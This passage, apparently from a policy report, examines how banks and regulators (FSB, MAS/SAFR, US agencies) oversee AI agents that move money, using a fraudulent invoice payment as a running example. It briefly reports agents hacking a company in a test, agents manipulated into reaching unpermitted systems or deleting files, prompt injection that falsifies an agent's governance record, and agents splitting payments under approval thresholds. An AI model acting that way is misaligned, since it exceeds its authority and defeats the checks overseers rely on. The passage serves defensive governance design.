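The Thai approach therefore seems best suited to decisions that are few, slow and hard to reverse. A bank already employs loan officers and has hours or days to decide on the baker's application, so requiring one of them to approve a refusal adds little expense or delay. For payments, someone has to decide which ones are important enough to stop for approval, and the bank is then basing its approval requirement on risk.

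### The Financial Stability Board's June draft

The most detailed international proposal for doing this comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which published a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final text on 15 October. Both contain 12 "sound practices", four on how the whole organisation governs AI and eight on managing individual uses. In the tenth, the FSB asks firms to match human oversight to how important and risky each use is, and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

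The draft describes oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. To create that incentive, the FSB suggested rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions. It also wanted firms to check whether reviewers' oversight was effective, and to have staff who had not helped build a system monitor it once it was live. Before buying a model, a firm should find out how much human oversight the vendor provides when updating it.

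The FSB listed six forms of oversight in the draft. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the baker's loan:

| Form in the June draft | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Keller approves the loan |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from software that monitors the work | Software warns an officer that the supplier's account number has changed |
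| Human on the loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | An officer takes over files on which the model reports low confidence |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has | The head of lending bars the agent from refusing loans |
| Kill switch | Stop the AI or reduce what it can do | The payments team switches the agent off and sends payments by hand |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's output | The baker challenges a refusal |

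A bank may need several of these forms at once, because they are not levels on a single scale. Contestability could help the baker after a wrongful refusal, but it would not recover money from a fraudster. A kill switch is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, which Knight Capital's staff did not. The "human on the loop" example also assumes that the model's stated confidence is low when its output is wrong. The van loan appeared in the memo as a plain fact, so a bank that waited for signs of doubt would have missed the error.

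The draft goes further where agents handle money. It suggests three controls, especially for customers' funds:

1. One person, or two people acting separately, must approve transactions above a certain value.
2. The agent has no direct access to the payment system, so a person has to carry out the payment.
3. The firm keeps a record of every transaction the agent makes.

If the bank applied the second control, the agent would fill in the payment form and an officer would send the money. The officer might still copy the fraudster's account number from the form, so the control works only if the officer checks the number against something other than the invoice. The first control depends on where the bank sets the limit, and the draft doesn't give a figure.

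The FSB also suggested that firms investigate reviewers who almost always approve an agent's recommendations, and those who override them so often that the agent must be faulty.

### What changed in October

The FSB's final text puts more weight on human approval. According to a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. It also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent needs a person's approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, describes these triggers as specific conditions that each institution sets for itself.

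The June draft already mentioned human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original task, but only as one item in a long list of things that some firms do. The FSB now clearly recommends it, and a board that ignores the recommendation will find that harder to explain to a supervisor.

Reuters linked the tightening to incidents such as one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The FSB itself cited feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

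DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent also tried to delete data files during the tests. A limit on transaction value would not have stopped these actions, because neither involves a payment. A rule requiring human approval for certain types of action, such as deleting files, might have stopped them.

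The FSB also dropped a suggestion, made in June, that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt human resources controls to them as their use grew. The comparison has some appeal because banks know how to manage people they don't fully trust. A new clerk gets a job description, limited access to the bank's systems and a supervisor who checks the work.

In October the FSB replaced that suggestion with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Suppose the bank tells a clerk to complete the baker's loan by Friday, and the clerk can't confirm the supplier's account number. The clerk will probably phone the supplier or miss the deadline, knowing without being told that paying a stranger doesn't complete the loan. An agent might use the unconfirmed number on the invoice because that is the quickest way to finish.

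An agent can also gain new abilities overnight, which employees usually don't. The final text says that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A clerk who has handled payments well for a year has earned some trust, but the same record is worth less for an agent that the bank connected to a new payment system last week.

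Calling an agent an employee might also have encouraged managers to think that they had delegated responsibility to it. A bank can discipline a clerk, and in Britain the clerk has to follow the regulators' conduct rules, but neither is true of software.

### How approval triggers work, and where they fail

Triggers let a bank's reviewers concentrate on fewer payments. Suppose that of the 2,000 payments a day, 60 are above €10,000 and 90 go to a new or changed account number. Twenty are in both groups, so 130 need approval. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 22 hours, or a day's work for three people. Checking every payment for three minutes would take 14 people.

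The €26,000 payment would qualify on both grounds. The changed account number matters more, because the reviewer then knows what to check. A reviewer who knows that the number has changed can call the supplier, while one who knows only that the payment is large may see that the amount matches the loan agreement and approve it.

The other 1,870 payments go out without anyone looking at them. The €500 payments would be among these, since each is below €10,000. A trigger based on the daily total sent to one supplier would work much better here. At 20 payments a minute, the agent would reach €10,000 after a minute and have to stop.

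A trigger for human review might also change what the agent does. If payments above €10,000 have to wait for a person, an agent could pay a supplier in three instalments of about €8,700 just to finish its task, without intending to deceive the bank. The bank would have to count related payments together, as banks already do to detect customers who split deposits to avoid reporting rules.

The main objection to this position is that banks set their own triggers and save money by setting them high. A bank that required approval only above €50,000 could truthfully say it had a clear, risk-based trigger, yet it would have sent the €26,000 automatically. Supervisors therefore have to examine how the bank chose the figure. They could ask it to run its triggers on a year of past payments and known frauds and report what the triggers would have caught. The FSB's approach is still the most practical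 of the four for payments, but its success will depend on how closely supervisors examine the triggers banks choose.

### Singapore's guidelines

MAS published its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026, eight days before the FSB's final text. The guidelines cover all types of AI and all financial institutions that MAS supervises. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for an approach that follows principles and varies with risk.

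MAS distinguishes low-risk from high-risk uses more clearly than the FSB's draft does. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies, such as not entering confidential client information into AI tools, are enough when poor results are unlikely to do material harm, as in proofreading emails or summarising notes of internal meetings. MAS expects stricter scrutiny and stronger controls for credit decisions and insurance underwriting.

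The baker's memo shows why a bank can't grade a tool by the kind of text it generates. Summarising a meeting and summarising three years of tax returns are similar tasks for a language model, but the tax summary feeds into a credit decision. The bank should therefore apply the stricter controls to the tax summary, even though the model only drafts it.

MAS also asks institutions to consider how much autonomy they have given a system when they assess its risk. They should keep an inventory of their AI uses that records which are approved and who is accountable for each. The inventory matters because a bank can't set approval triggers for an agent that head office doesn't know about.

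Institutions also remain accountable for AI that other companies supply. If a bank can't reduce the risks of a vendor's tool to an acceptable level, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the tool. A bank should therefore work out how it would process loans without the memo generator before relying on it.

Firms have a long time to comply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and the parts on controls and capabilities from 7 October 2028. A bank should therefore know what AI it has and how risky that AI is by the first date, and have full testing, monitoring and human oversight in place by the second.

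That order makes sense, but two years is a long time given how fast agents are changing. MAS has also left the question of agents partly open. It plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need, and it has separately proposed a framework called SAFR, which would add checks before an agent carries out a task, as CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported in July.

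Singapore and the FSB reached similar conclusions, but Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, also leads the FSB's work on AI, according to the FSB (2026). Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of an international consensus than two independent reviews would have been.

### Responsibility for the whole process

In May 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that some officials at the Bank of England and the FSB considered human review of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before generative AI.

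The process of paying the oven supplier starts when the baker forwards the invoice and ends when the right company has the money. The person responsible for that process could require staff to call the supplier, on a number the bank already has, whenever an account number changes. That rule protects every payment the bank makes, while an officer who approves payments one at a time protects only those on which he or she notices something odd.

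The experiments with radiologists and doctors support these officials, as does the Knight Capital case. A process owner, unlike the loan officer with 40 files a day, can also change what makes individual review fail, such as the number of files each officer receives.

Firms in Britain can already look to the Senior Managers Regime to work out who is responsible for payments, without needing a new theory of AI.

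However, accountability mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong. Even if the head of payments accepts full responsibility for the €26,000, the fraudster still has the money. Fear of being held responsible may encourage the head of payments to build good controls, but the effect is weaker if enforcement takes years, as it did at TSB. A bank could also use the officials' argument as an excuse to dismiss its reviewers without putting anything in their place.

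Responsibility for the process doesn't help an individual customer much either. The baker wants someone to open the statements and see that the van loan ended in March. If the bank refused the loan automatically, EU data protection law may give the baker a right to that kind of human intervention, but an executive who oversees 5,000 files a month can't provide it personally.

The officials' comments were about the outputs of generative AI and do not imply that agents may send money without approval. Five months later, the FSB itself called for approval triggers. The two ideas work well together if the person responsible for the process must also choose the triggers and test whether the reviewers catch problems.

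### Existing duties and the American exclusion

The US banking agencies have been the most reluctant to write guidance for AI agents. In 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, which is how banks validate, document and monitor models whose errors could cause losses. The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new version, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, because the technology is new and changing quickly.

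Banks must still operate in a safe and sound way, and the agencies expect them to use their own risk management to choose controls for tools outside the guidance. Other laws apply whatever software a bank uses. If the baker lived in Ohio, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would give the baker a right to learn the specific reasons for a refusal. If the bank cited existing debts, the baker might then point out that the van loan didn't exist.

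The FSB's change of position is a good argument for waiting before writing rules specific to AI agents. It proposed treating agents as synthetic employees in June and withdrew the idea in October. If a national regulator had put that idea into a binding rule, banks might have spent the summer adapting their personnel systems to software, and the regulator would have needed a formal process to undo the rule. General duties don't become outdated in this way, because a bank has to control its payments whether a clerk, a script or an agent sends them.

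The exclusion could lead a bank that follows SR 26-2 closely to test its more predictable tools more thoroughly than its less predictable ones. Suppose the bank uses a statistical model to estimate the baker's chance of default and a language model to write the memo. The guidance applies to the statistical model but not to the language model, although the language model produced the fictitious debt.

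The agencies promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including these newer kinds. They will then have to read the replies, decide whether to propose anything, and consult again, so American banks will probably have to rely on general duties for some time.

Firms won't wait for the agencies, though, and some already have working AI agents. Without guidance, a cautious bank may leave a useful tool switched off while a competitor lets the same tool send payments.

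Waiting seems easier to defend for drafting than for execution. If a drafting tool proves unreliable, the bank can recheck its memos and reconsider the refusals, though some customers will already have suffered. But the bank can't recall six months of payments made by an unreliable tool. The agencies would have a stronger case if they had left drafting tools to general duties and addressed tools that move money.

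Britain's FCA also relies on existing rules, but its October case studies explain them more fully. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has listed their use of AI, particularly generative AI, among the subjects it will examine more closely.

### Using AI to monitor AI

Human oversight gets harder as firms use more AI agents, whichever position a supervisor takes. The FSB acknowledged this in its June draft, suggesting that firms may need AI to monitor their AI as they add more uses. People would then respond to alerts instead of watching the agents themselves.

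The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together securities regulators, completed a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets on 25 May 2026. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the toolkit reports that some member authorities are experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses how another performs.

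Anthropic's test of its own product offers some support for the idea, because the automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But a monitoring model may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors. If both read the altered invoice, both may accept the account number printed on it. A simple non-AI program that compares the number with the bank's records would be more reliable.

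Someone also has to review what a monitor reports. Under the draft, firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. A bank with one person to read 300 alerts a day has the same fatigue problem with alerts that it had with approvals.

### What the industry wants

The FSB gave firms six weeks to comment on the draft. Respondents included the American Bankers Association, German and Spanish banking associations, and the AI Standards Lab (FSB, 2026).

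The Global Financial Markets Association represents large banks and other financial firms. In a letter dated 21 July, GFMA (2026) welcomed the FSB's work but asked the FSB to keep the text based on principles, so that its suggestions would not become prescriptive rules. JPMorganChase, America's largest bank, said it was "strongly aligned" with the FSB's approach.

Neither reply rejects human oversight. The disagreement is mostly about how specific the text should be. Large firms have reason to want flexibility, because their risk staff can work out the firm's own limits and a fixed rule might force them to redesign existing systems. Smaller firms may have more use for a worked example. The CFA Institute took nearly the opposite position from GFMA when it asked the FCA for clearer definitions.

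GFMA's worry that suggestions will become rules is plausible. In August, the American law firm Skadden argued in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that the practices were likely to influence supervisors. It advised institutions to consider comparing their own governance with the FSB's framework, two months before the FSB finished it. If many firms follow such advice, a supervisor may reasonably ask the others why they haven't.

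However, principles are also easier to satisfy on paper. "Appropriate and effective human oversight" could describe both Keller's 71 minutes with the baker's file and the forty seconds it took to refuse the loan with a click. The October triggers are a reasonable compromise because a bank has to write down when an agent must stop but can choose conditions that suit its business. An examiner can then test whether the agent does stop.

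GFMA addressed its letter to Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor who also chairs the FSB committee responsible for the draft. The American position is therefore closer to the FSB's than it might appear, since an agency that doesn't want to write domestic rules on agents can still support a voluntary international list of practices.

### Which texts are binding

| Text | Legal force |
|---|---|
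| FSB final text, October 2026 | Voluntary; firms can adapt it to their size and risks |
| MAS guidelines, October 2026 | Not law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm |
| Bank of Thailand policy, 2025 | A policy guideline for the firms the central bank supervises |
| SR 26-2, 2026 | Guidance, and it excludes generative and agentic AI |
| IOSCO toolkit, May 2026 | Optional tools for supervisors; it places no duties on firms |

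News reports can make these texts sound stronger than they are. The Straits Times, for instance, calls the Singapore guidelines "rules". MAS can't fine a bank just for departing from a guideline, though it may supervise the bank more closely. Banks are still likely to take the guidelines seriously because they depend on MAS for their licences.

The FSB has no power over individual banks. National authorities decide whether to use its work, and following the practices doesn't excuse a firm from local law. Its influence will depend on whether authorities put the approval triggers into their own rules or examinations.

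The binding rules are mostly older and were not written for AI agents. They include European and American controls on automated trading, the duties of British senior managers, the EU's limits on automated decisions about people, and the payee check on euro payments. None of them requires a person to approve the €26,000.

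## How can authority to execute be limited and traced to a person?

No rule requires a person to approve the €26,000, so the bank has to decide how much its payout agent may do alone. Banks already let staff sign for payments only up to a certain amount. A clerk usually respects that limit, but a language model can generate a payment that breaks a limit in its own instructions. The bank therefore needs software that enforces the limit and a record of who set it.

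### A mandate for the payout agent

A mandate is a written grant of limited authority. For the agent that pays out small-business loans it might look like this, with invented names and figures:

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Granted by | A. Moreau, head of payments |
| Agent | Payout agent 7, with its own entry in the bank's register |
| May do | Read signed loan agreements; prepare and send payments under them |
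| May not do | Add or edit payees; email anyone outside the bank |
| Needs a person's approval | Any payment above €10,000 or to a new or changed account number |
| Daily cap | €50,000 in payments that nobody has approved |
| Ends | 30 June, or earlier if the model, its prompt or its tools change |
| Who can stop it | Any payments officer, without asking a manager |

If the agent sends money to the wrong place within these terms, Moreau has to explain why the terms allowed it. If the first row didn't name anyone, the bank would have to work out who was responsible after the loss, when everyone involved has a reason to give a different account.

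*Agent Authorization Envelope* (2026) proposes a machine-readable version with three required parts: the mandate, the constraints on it and how long it is valid. Under the proposal, the person or organisation that deploys an agent is its "principal" and is ultimately accountable for what the agent does. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, so it has no official standing. The payout agent's principal could be the bank itself, so the bank would still have to add Moreau's name.

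The expiry row follows Han's argument that a bank should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the orchestration or the evidence the bank keeps changes materially. This is harder if the model runs on a vendor's servers, because the vendor can change it without anything changing at the bank. Unless the bank gets advance notice, the mandate may stay in force for an agent that differs from the one Moreau approved.

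### Limits outside the model

In *SARC*, a proposed design for governing agents, Besanson (2026) writes that companies often put their controls in prompts, dashboards or documents written afterwards. Including "never pay more than €10,000" in a prompt makes a larger payment less likely, but the model processes that line together with everything else it receives, including any hidden instruction in an invoice. A program in the harness that compares the amount with 10,000 applies the same limit whatever text the invoice contains.

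Besanson would have the bank specify where each constraint comes from, what condition to test, when to test it and what to do if the test fails. For example, the bank's fraud policy might require a check for changed account numbers. Just before sending a payment, the bank would compare the account number with its records and, if they differ, hold the payment and alert an officer. Writing this down forces someone to decide what happens when a test fails, which a policy document can leave vague.

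The agent also needs its own identity. If it shares a password with a programmer's test script, the bank's log will show the same user for both, and the bank can't cut off one without the other.

The agent's permissions should cover only its task. The ban on editing payees matters because the bank checks an invoice against its own record of the supplier's account. An agent that could edit that record could copy a fraudster's account number into it, and the fraudulent invoice would pass the check.

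Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent. A message telling it to stop is only more text for the model to process, so the stop switch should cancel the agent's credentials. The bank has to practise using the switch, as trading firms should with theirs. If staff in a drill take 12 minutes to find someone who can reach it, an agent wrongly paying out €10,000 a minute would cost the bank €120,000 in that time. The drill should also cover what staff do after the agent stops, since stopping it halfway through a loan may leave the supplier paid and the baker still waiting for the other €14,000.

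### SAFR, step by step

Singapore's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) combines most of these controls in one design. "Runtime" means when the agent tries to act, rather than during earlier testing. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision by an agent and its execution.

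Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the components. With the €26,000 payment, they would work like this:

1. The agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here it would state that the agent intends to pay €26,000 to the oven supplier under the baker's loan agreement, using the account number on an emailed invoice.
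2. Software checks the agent against the bank's register before it evaluates anything else.
3. The software retrieves the rules that apply from a "controls repository". They can come from the bank's policies, regulation, the terms of the product or a mandate that a customer has given.
4. A "disposition engine" tests the payment against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
5. An audit log records the result, whichever outcome it was.

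The examples in this table apply the four outcomes to the baker's loan:

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The software blocks the action | A payment of €60,000 under a €40,000 loan |
| Escalate | A person decides | €26,000 to a changed account number |
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A €300 delivery charge to a confirmed account |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, and the software flags it for monitoring | A second delivery charge on the same day |

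*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that help determine the outcome: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A bank that follows this list would involve a person in some small payments but not in some large routine ones.

The white paper also criticises how firms currently bring people into decisions. Boksic quotes its description of a typical escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails fit that description. Under SAFR, the officer would receive the evidence in a consistent form, and the envelope for the €26,000 payment would reveal the problem by listing an emailed invoice as the source of the account number. The officer could then call the supplier.

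This works only if someone has written the right rules. Suppose the bank had set the €10,000 threshold but forgotten to add a rule for changed account numbers. A €6,000 invoice altered to show a fraudster's account number would then pass every check. The bank would pay the fraudster, and the audit log would record the payment in full.

Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a law-firm commentary, compares the checkpoint to a machine-speed version of "four-eyes" approval, the banking practice of having a second person check a transaction. The comparison is too generous to the checkpoint, because a second person may notice something no rule covers, such as an oven supplier that suddenly has a bank account in another country.

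The envelope also has a weakness, because the agent fills it in. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that an attacker's hidden instructions could make the agent produce an envelope that is false but consistent. Boksic has a reason to stress this, since his company, Treblle, sells software that records what agents send to other systems. But he is right that the bank needs a separate record to compare with the envelope. The harness is a good place to make that record because it executes the tool calls.

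Fintech News Singapore reports that a bank can connect SAFR either by building agents that produce the governance record themselves or by installing a gateway that intercepts requests from existing agents. The gateway seems safer for payments if it is the only route to the payment system, because then an agent that skips a step can't send money.

### Who wrote SAFR, and has anyone tested it?

MAS published the white paper on 3 July 2026. According to Boksic, MAS developed SAFR with eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. These firms know how payments fail, but several also want to offer payments made by agents.

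Baker McKenzie notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate that any is coming. But Charltons Quantum advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier voluntary papers on AI in Singapore came to shape what MAS discusses with firms. This prediction comes from lawyers who advise such firms, but it is reasonable.

Firms have tried SAFR, but the public evidence doesn't show how well it works. MAS said in its announcement, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), that industry members had applied it to payments and treasury operations, wealth management, and client engagement. The last two examples mostly involve reviewing or drafting documents, so they are little evidence of whether the checkpoint would stop a bad payment. MAS gave no figures for how many actions the software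 had checked, how many wrong ones it had stopped or how many good ones it had delayed.

Pilots and sandbox tests, in which firms try a product under controlled conditions, were still to come. In November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, announced a sandbox for company treasuries and payment services, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. The lessons he described from SAFR's first phase, such as giving agents enough autonomy to be useful within clearly defined boundaries, are sensible principles rather than test results.

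Other banks may not be much further along. Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software, said many were still running AI pilots in controlled environments, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*.

### Tracing a payment back to a person

SAFR's audit log records the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the outcome, the rules applied, the reasons and the time each stage took. New entries can only go at the end, and any change to an old one leaves a trace. Anyone investigating the €26,000 payment could find the mandate that allowed it and see that Moreau had granted that mandate.

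The investigation might not end with Moreau, though. The log could show that an officer received the alert and approved the payment without calling the supplier, or that the alert never appeared because a programmer had switched off the rule a week earlier. The bank therefore needs to record who changed each rule as well as who granted each mandate, and it should record how many alerts the officer had that day.

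Even a complete list of outcomes may not explain a payment. Han calls the difference between the evidence an auditor needs and the evidence the bank has kept the "Verifiability Gap":

gap = evidence required − evidence available, or zero if the bank has enough

The formula is more of a definition than a measurement, since evidence has no agreed unit. For an agent that sends money, a log that contains only "auto-execute, 14:02" would leave a large gap. To understand the payment, an auditor also needs the invoice the agent read, the result of the payee check and the version of each rule in force at the time.

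Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute. Han points out that keeping a vendor's model at the same version doesn't preserve everything around it. Getting the same answer again may also prove little, because one of his credit studies found that a system could reproduce its results perfectly after losing the ability to tell applicants apart.

### What a €10,000 threshold misses

Moreau's mandate requires approval for any payment above €10,000. Suppose a fault makes the agent send fifty payments of €9,900 to the same confirmed supplier in one day. Each is below the threshold, so nobody sees them, and the bank loses €495,000.

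The daily cap of €50,000 limits the bank's loss to a tenth of what it would have been with only the threshold. The first five payments total €49,500, and the software blocks the sixth because it would bring the total to €59,400.

The cap has to include payments still in progress. Otherwise the agent could submit all fifty at once, while the recorded total was still zero, and each would pass. The software should deduct each amount from the day's allowance before it sends the payment.

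A cap on a single agent may not limit the bank's total loss. Ten agents with the same fault could each send €49,500, and the bank would again lose €495,000. One agent could lose the same amount in ten days if nobody asked why it kept reaching its cap. The bank needs a combined cap for agents that share a model or a data source, and someone should investigate the first time an agent reaches its individual cap.

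On a busy day, caps will also make the software block legitimate payments. A supplier might accept being paid a day late, but an employer with wages to pay might not accept the delay.

### When a review pays for itself

The bank could set its threshold by comparing what a review costs with what it saves. Suppose 0.1% of payments are wrong, the bank loses the whole amount of a wrong payment, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each review costs €15.

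expected saving = amount × 0.001 × 0.6

On this calculation, a review pays for itself only if the payment is above €15 ÷ 0.0006 = €25,000. For the €26,000 payment, the expected saving is €15.60, just above the €15 cost of the review.

The break-even amount depends heavily on the inputs. If tired reviewers catch only 30% of wrong payments, it doubles to €50,000. If 2% of payments to changed account numbers are wrong, their break-even amount falls to €1,250. The bank would then gain more from reviewing small payments to changed accounts than large ones to suppliers it has paid for years.

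There are also reasons to set the threshold below the break-even amount:

- **Rare errors are hard to count.** Suppose the bank has made 500 payments of a certain kind without a mistake. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, review pays for itself above roughly €4,200.
- **An irreversible payment can cost more than its amount.** If a wrong payment also leads to €10,000 in compensation and investigation costs that the bank can't recover, the break-even amount drops from €25,000 to €15,000.
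- **Errors can arrive together.** An error rate of 0.1% could mean two wrong payments a day out of 2,000. It could also mean no wrong payments for 999 days and 2,000 on the next, after a bad update. The formula gives the same threshold in both cases, but the second could ruin a small bank.

In the last case, a reviewer who finds one wrong payment early on the bad day also protects the later payments, because the bank can stop the agent before it sends the rest. If each randomly chosen review has an independent 60% chance of catching a wrong payment, three reviews have a 94% chance of catching at least one. The bank should therefore review a few payments below the threshold every morning, even though each review on its own loses money.

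### AI that monitors AI

A second model can check every payment, which people can't. Suppose this monitor flags 90% of wrong payments and 1% of good ones. Two of the bank's 2,000 daily payments are wrong, so the monitor produces about 22 alerts a day, of which 20 are false. One officer spending ten minutes on each alert would finish in under four hours, whereas checking every payment by hand would take 100 hours. About one alert in 12 would be a real problem, which may be often enough to keep the officer interested.

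The 90% figure depends on the monitor being able to catch the agent's mistakes whatever their cause. Suppose half of the wrong payments come from altered documents that both the agent and the monitor read, and the monitor catches only 10% of those but still 90% of the rest. Its overall rate then falls to 50%. Using another company's model as the monitor may help a little, but giving the monitor different evidence, such as the supplier's payment history, should help more.

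The bank must also decide what the monitor may do. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a comment on the FSB's June draft, warns that an institution's authority to act can move unnoticed into the behaviour of a probabilistic model. That would happen here if the bank let the monitor release payments whenever it reported high confidence, because the bank would have delegated approval to a second model, perhaps without a mandate for it.

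A safer rule would let the monitor hold a payment but not release one that a fixed limit has blocked. The monitor could then delay payments but not raise the agent's limits. It can still miss problems, and a person has to be responsible for that. Moreau, or whoever chose the monitor, has to find out how often it fails and make sure officers don't stop checking because they assume the software already has.

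### Payments that customers delegate

Customers have begun to use their own agents. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, describes a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". Shoppers who used to choose a product and press a button can now give an agent a goal and let it choose.

Davidovic and Tourpe divide such a payment into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets the request, searches and compares. In the second, fixed rules determine whether the payment may go ahead. The third settles it, usually permanently. They would keep the language model in the first layer because it can respond differently to the same request, and payment systems need predictable results. This separation is the harness's permission check on a larger scale. They present it as a design principle and don't claim that every existing system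 follows it.

The second layer needs proof of what the customer wanted. Under most payment laws, Davidovic and Tourpe note, a payment should be traceable to an instruction from the account holder, but a customer who delegates may never have seen the particular purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is meant to fill this gap with digitally signed mandates that specify the agent's identity, what it may do, its limits and any conditions.

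Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, the documentation for a separate software tool that borrows AP2's terms, distinguishes two kinds of mandate. An intent mandate records what the customer wants, with a spending cap and perhaps an expiry date. A cart mandate records the particular action the agent proposes. Under AP2, a shopper who is present can approve the cart, while one who is away signs only an intent mandate, in advance.

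According to Davidovic and Tourpe, Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Suite use registration, digital signatures and tokens to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. A token stands in for the card number, so the agent can pay without having access to it. The payment company Stripe has a similar system.

Many people give an AI agent their banking password as a shortcut. The bank's systems then can't distinguish the agent from the customer, and the agent has all the customer's permissions, according to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Chia advised consumers not to share their passwords with agents.

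### Who pays for the wrong dishwasher?

Suppose the baker asks a shopping agent to buy a quiet dishwasher for the flat for no more than €600. The agent stays within its mandate and buys a popular model for €580, but the dishwasher is 60 centimetres wide and won't fit the 45-centimetre gap in the kitchen.

The baker's bank probably owes nothing. EU law generally makes banks refund payments the customer did not authorise, but the baker authorised purchases up to €600. The shop delivered what it had advertised, but consumers in the EU can return most online purchases within 14 days, so the baker might lose only the cost of sending a dishwasher back. On a non-refundable flight, the baker could lose the full price. A self-employed person buying for their business wouldn't have the 14-day right of return either.

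The agent's provider is the remaining party that might be responsible. If the agent told the baker that the dishwasher would fit, the reasoning in the Air Canada case might help the baker. If the agent only chose badly, the provider's responsibility depends largely on the terms it wrote.

A more precise mandate would protect the baker better, but people rarely think of every requirement, and software can check the price, seller and date more easily than whether a dishwasher is quiet. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026), another Internet-Draft, similarly argues that a signature or a stored mandate can be valid while the payment is wrong. Although a signed mandate is good evidence that the baker allowed a purchase of up to €600, it provides almost no evidence that the baker wanted this dishwasher.

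There is a fair argument for making the provider pay at least the return costs. The provider can improve the agent, for instance by making it ask about the width, and can spread the cost of mistakes over many customers. The provider may also earn more when the agent buys than when the agent stops to ask. Davidovic and Tourpe report that OpenAI's checkout service introduced a 4% fee on purchases completed by agents, which would be about €23 here. But customers who never paid for mistakes would have little reason to write careful mandates.

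Large American banks have made customers responsible for what their AI agents do, even when an agent exceeds its instructions. Under JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, according to The National Law Review. Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 treat all transactions by a customer's agent as authorised. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports similar changes at Citibank, Citizens and PNC. Citibank's change covers other companies' agents but not the bank's own AI tools.

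If the baker banked with one of them and the agent spent $900 against a $600 limit, the bank would treat the purchase as the baker's own. These terms may not settle every dispute. US law lets banks treat transfers by someone the customer has given access as authorised until the customer tells them otherwise, but it was written with people in mind. Customers also can't sign away their rights under that law. Some officials think it needs clarifying, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

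The banks have a reasonable case for blocking agents that log in with passwords, because a bank can't enforce a mandate it has never seen. They also have a commercial motive, since agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. The Paypers cites an estimate that this could cost the three largest holders $47 billion a year. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* noted in October that there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity that had alarmed the banks.

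Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable. MAS is taking a different approach, a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank see whom an agent represents and what its mandate allows. In the planned treasury sandbox, the company will set the agent's mandate and the bank will set the controls, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

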